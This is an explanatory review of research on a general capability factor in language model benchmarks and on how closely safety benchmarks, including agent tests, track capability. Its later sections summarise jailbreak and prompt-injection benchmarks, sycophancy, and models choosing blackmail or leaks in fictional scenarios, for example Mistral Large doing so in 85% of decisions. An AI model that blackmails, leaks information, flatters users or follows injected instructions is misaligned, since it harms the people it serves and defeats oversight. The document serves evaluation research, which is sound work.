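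There seems to be some structure beyond the general factor, but it is weak, and researchers' choices affect how much of it they find. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found one general factor, but scores on the knowledge test MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K were still correlated after accounting for it, probably because MMLU includes mathematics questions. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used looser rules for how many factors to keep and found eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

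### Model size and release date

Kearns suspected that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for model size. The data were scores for 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 types of puzzle, such as spotting sarcasm or keeping track of objects as people swap them. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. A curve based only on the number of parameters explained 47% of the variation between models on that factor.

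Kearns then built a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence its scores. In this statistical model, scores rise along an S-shaped curve, since they can't go above 100% or fall far below the rate for guessing. The dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor had been an illusion created by scale.

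The results don't fully support this. A version with the S-shaped curve but without model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the factor. The new model predicted scores on unseen puzzles with a lower average error than Ruan and colleagues' method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a simpler and more informative calculation from the same study, Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains. Meehl's objection to adjusting for social class applies here too, because the number of parameters is an incomplete measure of scale. Developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text.

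Developers don't publish the size of many recent models, so researchers use the release date instead. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed five benchmarks across the 19 models with scores on all of them. Removing the upward trend over time reduced the average correlation from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's panel, the same adjustment reduced the first factor's share of the common variance from 75% to 60%, but the margin of error included no reduction. Parallel analysis still supported exactly one dimension in both studies. Release date also reflects real improvements in data and methods, so removing its effect may discard some of the capability researchers want to study.

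The table compares the main results before any of these adjustments. Kearns and Zhu calculated average correlations from ranks, and the other averages use the scores themselves.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Factor, 33% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | Factor, 66% of variance |
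| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | – | Component, about 80% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | Factor, 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | Factor, 75% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 0.82 | Component, 90% of variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | Component, 79% of variance |

### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the first component now explains less of the variance in language model scores than it once did. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, it explained 92% of the variance in the five benchmarks. Among seven models from April to September 2024, it explained 77%. For later models the figure was 64%, but it came from only four models and four benchmarks, too few for parallel analysis. According to Krakauer, the share fell because developers at first all took the same approach, building larger models and using more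 data, and then began to specialise in areas such as step-by-step reasoning, coding and tool use.

This is plausible, but fourteen models are too few to establish it. The share could also fall without any specialisation. Tests correlate strongly when a panel includes both very weak and very strong models, because differences in general capability outweigh all others. The same tests correlate less when the models are about equally strong, even though the underlying abilities work the same way. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ on the easier tests.

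Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between abilities by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But the calculation makes negative correlations almost inevitable. The first component was close to a simple average of the five scores. Subtracting that average leaves remainders that add up to about zero for each model, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs.

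Two pairs of scores remained positively correlated: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. These pairs suggest smaller groupings beneath the general factor, though no second component in the study passed parallel analysis.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests. It was published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI and combines 39 benchmarks into a capabilities index. After the release of Gemini 3, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance. The benchmarks that mattered most to it, which included tests of science, mathematics, coding and games, all had positive weights of similar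 size.

Epoch AI's figure of half is well below the 75% to 90% in several narrower studies. One likely reason is that its collection also includes tests of video understanding, computer use and visual reasoning. The exact figure is uncertain because many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. These estimates could strengthen the main pattern, because they are based on the assumption that models with similar scores on some tests have similar scores on others.

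The second component was near the limit of what random data would produce. It had positive weights for tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights for video, visual physics and very difficult mathematics. A colleague of the post's author recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

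Epoch AI used this result to compare two explanations of the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

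Both the contingent world and the deep world have precedents. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else, as in a contingent world. Large models trained simply to predict text from the web overtook specialised systems on many language tasks, as in a deep world.

Epoch AI considered "Claudiness" a small piece of evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models at the time were excellent at agentic coding but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one ability had determined all the scores, the work on coding should have improved both. Epoch AI acknowledged that the evidence is thin. The component barely stood out from noise, and its extremes include two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three of GPT-4o, so part of it may come from counting similar models several times.

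### Why do the scores move together?

The best evidence for a common cause is the effect of compute. Within a single family, the developer uses similar data and methods for every model, and the larger models still do better on the general component, so the whole pattern is unlikely to come from developers working on each benchmark separately. But this doesn't show that there is one ability, because extra compute could improve hundreds of separate skills at once. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction training was associated with better reasoning and worse text prediction, which also counts against a single ability.

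Developers try to improve everything at once, which probably explains part of the pattern. They know which benchmarks people will use to judge a new model, and they collect specialised data and practice tasks for many skills. A well-funded developer can afford more of both, so its models score higher across benchmarks. Adjusting for release date removes some of this effect, but two models released on the same day can still have very different budgets. The correlations that remain may therefore reflect money as much as ability.

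Differences in training data could also make scores on different benchmarks correlate. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, but the overlap can't produce correlations by itself, because identical data could not explain why some models score higher than others. Training on more or better text, however, might help a model with history, law and science together. Leaked test questions could also raise scores across subjects, if some models had seen the answers to many benchmarks during training. Zhu reports that in a related study, leaving out benchmarks with signs of leakage barely changed the ranking of models (a rank correlation of 0.998). That suggests leakage isn't the main cause, provided the researchers identified most of the affected benchmarks.

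Tests may also correlate because they share a format. All of the puzzles in Kearns's study were multiple-choice, so a model that handles such questions badly would score lower on all of them. Format can affect scores. When Haznitrama and colleagues removed the answer options from a set of pattern puzzles, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 54% to 61%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 39%. But Zhu's benchmarks ranged from science questions to tasks in which a model operates a computer terminal, and their average correlation was even higher than in Kearns's data, so a shared format is at most a partial explanation.

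Finally, many models in these panels are closely related. Many of the 3,862 models that Ilić and Gignac started with were slightly altered copies of others. They made three versions of their panel, with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, by removing progressively more of the near-duplicates, and got similar results each time. When Zhu kept one configuration per model, the first factor's share of the common variance rose from 75% to 90%. Duplicates therefore don't seem to create the general factor, but they make a panel look more informative than it is, which matters for significance tests.

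Several of these causes probably act together. A large budget buys compute, better text and more specialised training, and a panel of finished models doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### Why factor analysis can't settle the question

Collecting more scores would not solve this problem. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. In his account, the mind has many independent elements, each test draws on a large sample of them, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

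We can easily check the idea with invented numbers. Suppose language models have 1,000 independent skills, all equally important and equally variable, and a model's score on a test is the sum of the skills the test uses. Test A uses 810 skills and test B uses 640, with each set picked at random. The correlation between scores on the two tests follows in three steps.

1. Test A uses 81% of all the skills, so it should include about 81% of the 640 that test B uses. The two tests will therefore have about 0.81 × 640, or 518, skills in common.
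2. When skills are independent, the correlation between two sums is the number of shared skills divided by the square root of the product of the two totals.
3. The square root of 810 × 640 is 720, and 518 divided by 720 is 0.72.

A single factor with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 also gives a correlation of 0.72. Each loading is the square root of the share of skills the test uses (81% and 64%), so a third test that used 49% of the skills would behave like one with a loading of 0.7. The same rule holds for any number of tests. A researcher who analysed the scores would find one strong general factor, even though the skills in the example are unconnected.

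The main difficulty with applying this account to language models is that it requires a lot of overlap between tests. An average correlation of 0.73 implies that typical tests share about 73% of the skills they use, which seems high for history and algebra. Still, almost every benchmark requires a model to understand a question in English, follow instructions, keep track of details and give an answer in the right form. The skills may also not be independent. If compute improves all of them together, the tests can correlate strongly with much less overlap.

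In the formula for factor analysis, the factor is only a number that differs between models and affects all of their scores. An ability inside the model, the compute used to train it, or the money its developer spent would fit the formula equally well. Krakauer makes a similar point by borrowing psychology's distinction between a general factor, which is a statistical summary, and a general ability that causes the scores. The evidence for a general factor in language models is strong, but it doesn't establish that a general ability causes the scores.

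Experiments can help explain why scores on different tests correlate. A researcher could train a model further in one skill and see which other scores improve. If a single ability underlies the scores, training that raises it should help on nearly every test. If the tests draw on many overlapping skills, the gains should appear mainly on tests that use the trained skill. If the abilities are entirely separate, the gains should hardly spread to other tests.

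Another approach, which Epoch AI suggests, is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether it still correlates with general capability. If developers had never prepared for such a test, their efforts to improve everything would not easily explain a strong correlation. But outsiders don't know what a model's training data contained, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual.

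Meehl's argument applies whether general capability is one ability, many overlapping skills or the effect of a large budget, because in each case it makes directional predictions easy to satisfy.

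## Which safety benchmarks followed capability in the first large survey?

*Safetywashing*, the 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, was the first large survey of how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. Its panel consists of open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5, so its figures are now dated, and later tests have produced more mixed results. The panel also lacked the strongest models of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a clearly higher capabilities score than any of the open models.

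Some of the survey's tests also now leave little room to tell leading models apart, because the models score close to the maximum. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99 for six leading models on BBQ, one of the survey's bias tests.

The paper has two versions, a preprint and one published in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The versions use slightly different models and tests, and they give opposite results on two benchmarks.

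### The method step by step

The calculation has six steps.

1. The researchers ran every model on a set of capability benchmarks. They put the scores in a matrix, A, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column in the usual way.
2. They calculated the rank correlation between every pair of columns. Ranks are less sensitive than raw scores to a single unusual model.
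3. From these correlations they extracted the first principal component. It gives a list of weights, v, with one weight per benchmark. Benchmarks that move more closely with the others get larger weights.
4. They used the weights to combine each model's rescaled scores into a capabilities score. In matrix notation the capabilities scores are Av.
5. They ran the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and calculated its capabilities correlation.
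6. In the preprint they repeated step 5 with each model's training compute in place of its capabilities score.

They followed these steps separately for base models and for chat models, which developers have trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. In the conference version, the first component explained 72% of the variance in ranks among base models and 71% among chat models, much as in other panels. The weighting in step 3 probably matters little. In a discussion below *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post summarising the survey, one of its authors suspected that a plain average of the benchmarks would have given very similar results.

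The preprint counts a capabilities correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, its capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. Among chat models, the capabilities score correlated at 0.83 with the knowledge test MMLU and at 0.62 with MATH, a set of competition problems, both of which help produce the score. A safety benchmark with a correlation of 0.80 therefore follows the capabilities score about as closely as MMLU does, and more closely than MATH does.

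Capability and compute correlated at about 0.96, so the correlations with compute in step 6 add little to the correlations with capability.

The preprint's 26 chat models come from only eight developers, and eight are different sizes of Qwen 1.5. Even if all 26 were independent, a measured correlation of −0.31 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.1, and a measured correlation of 0.82 with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.9. The sample is large enough to separate the high group of benchmarks from the low group, but too small to rank the benchmarks reliably within each group.

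### The results

The table gives the preprint's main results for chat models.

| Group | Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| High | ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| High | ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen to fool older models | 0.82 | 0.86 |
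| High | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| High | MT-Bench | Quality of replies in conversation | 0.79 | – |
| High | GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Low or mixed | Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Low or mixed | CrowS-Pairs | Stereotyped sentences | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Low or mixed | BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotyped guesses | −0.37 | −0.18 |
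| Low or mixed | HarmBench with three kinds of jailbreak | Resistance to prompts that try to defeat refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 | −0.09 to −0.23 |
| Negative | MACHIAVELLI | Harmful choices in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Negative | Sycophancy | Telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Negative | WMDP | Hazardous knowledge, with low accuracy counted as safe | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.83 to −0.91 |

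Several tests in the high group have names that suggest they measure something quite different from general capability. In psychology, the jangle fallacy is the mistaken belief that two things must be different because they have different names, when both reflect the same underlying factor. Ren and colleagues suggest that some safety benchmarks are examples of it.

GPQA and QuALITY are the easiest cases to explain. Researchers use them to study scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. GPQA's questions were meant to be hard enough for realistic experiments of this kind. But a model's own score on GPQA mainly reflects how much science it can do, so a high correlation with general capability is expected. The conference version counts GPQA among its capability benchmarks.

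Results varied more among tests of whether models give the answers people prefer. MT-Bench reached 0.79, but Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, reached only 0.62, and AlpacaEval, a similar test, reached 0.60.

A benchmark's correlation with capability can depend as much on the scoring rule as on the questions. In one version of TruthfulQA, models answer in their own words and GPT-4o judges the answers. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.33 when the score counted only whether answers were true, and 0.73 when it also counted whether they were informative. A model that replies "I have no comment" says nothing false but gives no information, so the combined score favours models that know the answer.

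### Old attacks and jailbreaks

An adversarial robustness test checks whether a model still behaves well when someone is trying to make it fail. Scores on the older tests mostly followed capability. AdvGLUE, for example, adds typos, paraphrases and misleading sentences to ordinary language questions. Its capabilities correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the same kinds of questions without the attacks, so adding the attacks did not separate robustness from capability.

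More capable chat models, however, were no better at resisting any of three kinds of jailbreak, and perhaps slightly worse. The researchers combined the harmful requests in HarmBench with jailbreak prompts written by people, prompts that another language model refined by trial and error, and strings of characters that an algorithm optimised. Image classifiers showed a similar split. Performance on naturally confusing photographs correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.98, but resistance to tiny, calculated changes in the pixels correlated with it at −0.42.

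With the human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −0.79 among base models but only −0.31 among chat models. This is probably because base models have had little or no training to refuse, so a more capable one is better at producing whatever the prompt calls for. Chat models vary in how much refusal training they have had, and this need not depend on their capability. The Future of Life Institute's figures for late 2025 fit this explanation. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on HarmBench and Grok 4 only 0.40, although both were among the most capable models at the time.

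Tests of instruction following showed a similar pattern. The correlation with capability was 0.58 for simple requirements such as a word count. On RuLES, which gives models rules to obey in short scenarios, it fell from 0.42 in the basic tests to 0.16 when a user was trying to make the model break a rule. The result for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, depended almost entirely on which formula the researchers used.

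### Hazardous knowledge and the minus sign

WMDP has a strong negative correlation with capability because the survey reverses its scoring. The benchmark is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Models that know more biology tend to get more of the biology questions right, and the survey counts those correct answers as less safe. Without the reversed scoring, WMDP would be near the top of the table. The preprint calls the negative correlation obvious.

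WMDP is still useful for its intended purpose of checking whether a method for removing dangerous knowledge has worked. It is also hard to use for safetywashing, because a developer who only makes a model more capable will usually get a worse score. But the sign of the correlation doesn't matter when judging whether a score is independent of capability, so sycophancy, at −0.67, is far from independent too.

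### Moral knowledge and moral behaviour

ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise everyday moral considerations. MACHIAVELLI puts the model in text-based adventure games and records how often it seeks power, harms other characters or breaks ethical rules. ETHICS had a high positive correlation with capability, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test had negative correlations. The preprint suggests that tests of moral knowledge may mostly measure capability, while tests of how a model tends to behave may not.

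A model could learn what people consider wrong without becoming less inclined to do it, but the preprint warns readers never to rely on such a distinction without measuring the correlation. A recurring criticism in the survey is that plausible verbal arguments predicted the correlations badly. For example, people had used much the same arguments to claim that two kinds of robustness test, the older attacks and jailbreaks, both measured something separate from capability.

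Some of the survey's other results don't fit the split between knowledge and propensity well. The part of ETHICS about duties is a knowledge test like the rest, but its correlation with capability was only 0.39. A test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks measures a propensity, but its correlation was positive among chat models (0.40 in the preprint and 0.55 in the conference version) and slightly negative among base models in both versions. Chat training seems to have linked this propensity to capability, so we can't use the split to predict which tests will follow capability.

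### Where the two versions disagree

The preprint covers 26 chat models and 27 base models, and calculates capabilities scores from 12 benchmarks. The conference version covers 22 chat models and 24 base models, and uses 14 benchmarks for the scores. Most of the results barely changed. In the conference version, the correlation with capabilities scores is 0.80 for ETHICS, 0.83 for TruthfulQA and −0.73 for sycophancy.

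On BBQ's ambiguous questions, however, the correlation with capability among chat models is −0.37 in the preprint and 0.29 in the conference version. These questions describe two people but don't give enough information to tell which one, for example, used drugs. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a biased model picks the person who fits the stereotype.

The four chat models missing from the conference version's list are Mixtral 8x22B, DBRX, Falcon 180B and the smallest Qwen 1.5. The formula for rank correlation shows that their absence can't explain the whole difference.

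1. With 22 models, a correlation of 0.29 means that the squared differences between the two rankings add up to about 1,257.
2. The added models would lower the correlation most if they were at opposite ends of the two rankings, for example the most capable and also the most biased. Four such models would raise the sum by 2,308, to 3,565.
3. With 26 models, the correlation would then be 1 − 3,565/2,925, or about −0.22.

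This assumes that the other 22 models keep the same order on both measures. The change in capability benchmarks could have altered the order, but the results for ETHICS and TruthfulQA suggest that any effect was small.

The scoring may have changed between versions, since neither states which BBQ measure it used. But simply reversing the score would also have changed the sign for base models, whose correlation is positive in both versions (0.31 and 0.25). A copying error is also possible, because another bias test in the preprint's full results has exactly the same chat correlation as BBQ, −37.3%. None of this establishes the cause. Both chat correlations are below the preprint's threshold for a high correlation, so BBQ stays in the low group, but neither sign is reliable.

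The disagreement over MACHIAVELLI is more serious, because the two versions draw opposite conclusions from it. In the preprint, more capable chat models behave worse, while in the conference version Ren and colleagues conclude that power-seeking and ethical violations decrease as capability rises. The correlations are almost the same size but have opposite signs. For power-seeking, the correlation is −0.46 in the preprint and 0.46 in the conference version, and for violations it is −0.53 and 0.55. According to both versions, the researchers reversed the raw scores so that higher would mean safer. One version probably has the sign wrong, but the papers don't show which. The preprint also reports that MACHIAVELLI scores changed little from model to model. A rank correlation hides this limitation because it ignores the size of the differences between scores.

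MACHIAVELLI is therefore weak evidence about how capability affects moral behaviour. The sycophancy result is firmer because it is strongly negative in both versions and for both base and chat models.

### Does the choice of capability benchmarks matter?

For a sensitivity analysis in the conference version, Ren and colleagues removed one capability benchmark at a time and recalculated the capabilities scores. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They focused on the five models whose scores changed most.

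Among base models, no benchmark had more than a small effect. Among chat models, six had small effects and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, had a medium effect. Removing MATH changed the scores of two base models, Falcon 40B and Gemma 7B, by an unusually large percentage. But both models have capabilities scores close to zero in the preprint, so even a small shift is a large percentage change.

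The analysis supports the capabilities score but doesn't test the choice of models, which may matter more. Removing all the Qwen models, for example, would have shown how much the correlations depend on one family.

The conference version reports a second, more directly relevant check, in which the researchers split the capability benchmarks into mathematics, knowledge and common sense and calculated the safety correlations for each.

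| Safety benchmark | Mathematics | Knowledge | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| AdvGLUE | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.36 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.69 | −0.58 |
| WMDP, biology | −0.69 | −0.95 | −0.79 |

The broad pattern holds for all three types of capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate less with mathematics than with knowledge, which makes sense given their questions, although the mathematics score comes from only two benchmarks and is probably noisier. Sycophancy correlates about equally with all three, so its correlation with capability doesn't seem to come from one particular skill.

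### Safetywashing

The preprint concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined are highly correlated with capability. The abstract of the conference version by Ren and colleagues says only "many." The figure of half is rough and depends on which tests the researchers included. For example, the conference version moves GPQA from the safety tests to the capability tests, which changes the count. The survey also left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

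The word "safetywashing" in the paper's title is modelled on "greenwashing". It means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety, deliberately or not. The preprint describes three ways this can happen. People may assume research is about safety because a safety team or well-known safety researcher produced it. Companies may report flattering benchmarks to appear responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. Researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

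BBQ, for example, includes both ambiguous questions and questions whose answers are in the passage. The second set is largely a reading test, with a capabilities correlation of 0.77, and BBQ's makers included it as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. According to the preprint, Google DeepMind nevertheless used scores on this set as safety metrics when it released its Gemma models. The preprint concludes that instructions from a benchmark's makers are not enough to prevent misuse, and that developers should avoid safety benchmarks with high capabilities correlations altogether.

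The survey recommends that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation and try to design the benchmark to keep that correlation low. It also recommends that developers claim a safety improvement only if it exceeds what greater capability alone would have produced.

The conference version adds a recommendation that at first seems to contradict this. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to work on benchmarks that have low correlations with capability, but also to invent training methods that raise those correlations. Their reasoning comes from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues that methods able to exploit growing computing power eventually beat those that can't. If a safety property already improves with scale, future models will probably get better at it without special effort, so researchers should spend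 their time on properties that don't. If they find a training method that ties such a property to capability, later models will improve on it too, and the researchers can move on to another problem. This assumes that the benchmark measures the property properly, which a correlation alone can't establish.

The advice also depends on correlations lasting long enough to guide research. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* objected that newer models may be both more capable and safer because developers had done more safety work by the time they trained them, and that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with particular safety training. One of the survey's authors agreed that the correlations don't show causes and depend on the choice of models and benchmarks, but called them a "practical starting point" for finding problems that scale won't solve.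 The author thought the method made most sense for models trained in similar ways, or even for a single family. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* predicts that sycophancy could become more correlated with scale as models improve, as TruthfulQA did.

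## Do agent tests and newer safety suites show the same pattern?

Newer studies have found a weaker and less consistent link between capability and safety scores than the 2024 survey did. Many of them test agents, models that use tools such as email, files and web browsers to carry out tasks. An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its words, so these tests are quite different from multiple-choice tests.

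Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether someone choosing a model for an agent could rely on a single safety benchmark. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025:

- R-Judge gives a model 571 records of agents at work and asks whether each one is unsafe.
- InjecAgent tests prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. Models score higher the less often they follow the hidden instructions.
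- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks with several steps. Models score higher the less of each task they complete.
- AgentDojo also tests prompt injection, but only five models have results, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

The capability measure is the average of each model's rescaled results on MMLU and GPQA. It covers knowledge and reasoning but not tool use, so it may miss some of the capability that matters most in an agent.

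### Different tests, different rankings

Eighteen models have results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and the table shows five of them. The R-Judge column gives specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless. Higher numbers are safer in all three safety columns.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 30 |
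| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 50 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 44 |

R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm ranked the models differently. The rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm, whereas capability benchmarks usually correlate at 0.6 or more. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge specificity. Noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because two random halves of the same benchmark ranked the models almost identically. The tests target different behaviours, so the low correlations don't mean that any of them is faulty, but one test can't replace another.

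AgentHarm scores a failed attempt at a harmful task the same as a refusal. Llama 3.1 8B answered 30% of the GPQA questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, so incompetence may explain part of its high AgentHarm score.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates incompetence from caution in eight models that operate phones. It records whether an agent does anything relevant at a risky moment and, if so, whether it chooses a safe action. Performance on ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.91 with doing something relevant, but only at 0.24 with choosing safely. With eight models, the true value of the weaker correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Still, a test that counts inaction as safe could easily misrepresent how safety changes with capability.

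Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, also found little agreement between agent tests. They compared 12 newer models on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which measures how often agents break ethical or legal limits to meet a target. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.10. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical, and four unrelated rankings would give about 0.25 on average.

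Some models ranked very differently across the benchmarks. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did very little of the harmful work in AgentHarm, yet every AgentDojo attack on them succeeded. Li and colleagues suggest that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including the attacker's. If so, greater capability could improve one safety score and worsen another. But Li and colleagues did not compare the safety scores with a measure of capability.

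The figure of 0.10 also needs caution. Only 11 models had complete results, and ten of them scored exactly zero for following injected instructions on InjecAgent, so that test could hardly rank them. The reversals between the other tests are better evidence of disagreement than the overall figure.

### How to score 0.69 by always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge's official score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), or 2PR/(P + R). Precision is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe.

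Wang and colleagues worked out what a model would score if it called every record unsafe.

1. It would detect every unsafe record, so R = 1.
2. Its verdicts would be correct whenever a record really was unsafe. If π is the share of unsafe records, P = π.
3. Putting these values into the formula gives F1 = 2π/(1 + π).
4. In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and F1 is 1.054/1.527, or 0.69.

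Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the harmless records but scored only 0.702, because it missed many unsafe ones and F1 gives no direct credit for recognising harmless ones.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It averages the share of unsafe records and the share of harmless records that a model labels correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

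The apparent link with capability also depends on the score used. Across 20 models, MMLU correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy and 0.76 with F1, but only 0.16 with specificity. For GPQA, the correlations were 0.49, 0.62 and 0.07, respectively.

A likely reason is that specificity depends heavily on how readily a model calls something unsafe. A model that does so readily detects more unsafe records but also flags more harmless ones. Balanced accuracy largely cancels out this tendency and measures how well the model distinguishes unsafe records from harmless ones. It mostly reflects a capability, while specificity also reflects a propensity. A survey that included R-Judge could therefore classify the benchmark as closely tied to general capability or almost unrelated to it, depending on which score the survey used.

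### A correlation that disappeared

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm across 18 models. Their early analysis of seven models had given a correlation of −0.64, which seemed to show a trade-off in which models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour were more willing to do harm.

Seven models are too few to show a trade-off like this. Two unrelated rankings of seven models correlate at 0.64 or more, in either direction, about 14% of the time. With 18 models, this happens less than 1% of the time. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

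The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge specificity also fell, from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20. Anyone who looked at only the first nine would have concluded that specificity measures almost the same thing as capability.

Even 18 models from eight developers are too few to estimate the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm precisely. The correlation was 0.02 across all 18, but leaving out one developer at a time gave values between −0.22 and 0.39. A larger panel would reduce this uncertainty, especially if the new models came from new developers, but it wouldn't reduce confounding.

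### Capability, task success and misconduct

Wang and colleagues also compared capability with three outcomes outside the four benchmarks. The first was success on 40 retail tasks in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. The second was what models did in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information, with 100 decisions recorded per model. The third was whether models complied with forbidden requests combined with three kinds of jailbreak prompt. The second and third tests were later repeated on a larger panel that included newer models.

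| Outcome, scored so that higher is better | Correlation with capability, first panel | Correlation with capability, larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Success on retail tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | – |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

More capable models in the first panel completed more of the retail tasks but tended to behave worse in the fictional scenarios, with some large exceptions. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while o3-mini, which scored far higher on GPQA, did so in 1%.

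The negative correlation was much weaker in the larger panel, and among the 19 new models alone the correlation was 0.07. But the margins of error are wide. The first panel's correlation of −0.44 is compatible with a true value from −0.85 to 0.09, and the change between panels could be due to chance, so we can't tell whether newer models differ from older ones.

The contrast between task success and misconduct is firmer. On the 20 models with both results, the two correlations with capability differed by 1.00, with an uncertainty interval from 0.49 to 1.48. The difference remained when the researchers left out any one model or developer. They didn't repeat the retail tasks on the larger panel, so nobody knows whether the contrast would be as strong there.

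After adjustment for capability, no safety score had a clear link with task success. The largest remaining correlation was 0.23 in absolute value. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because a panel of this size could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more.

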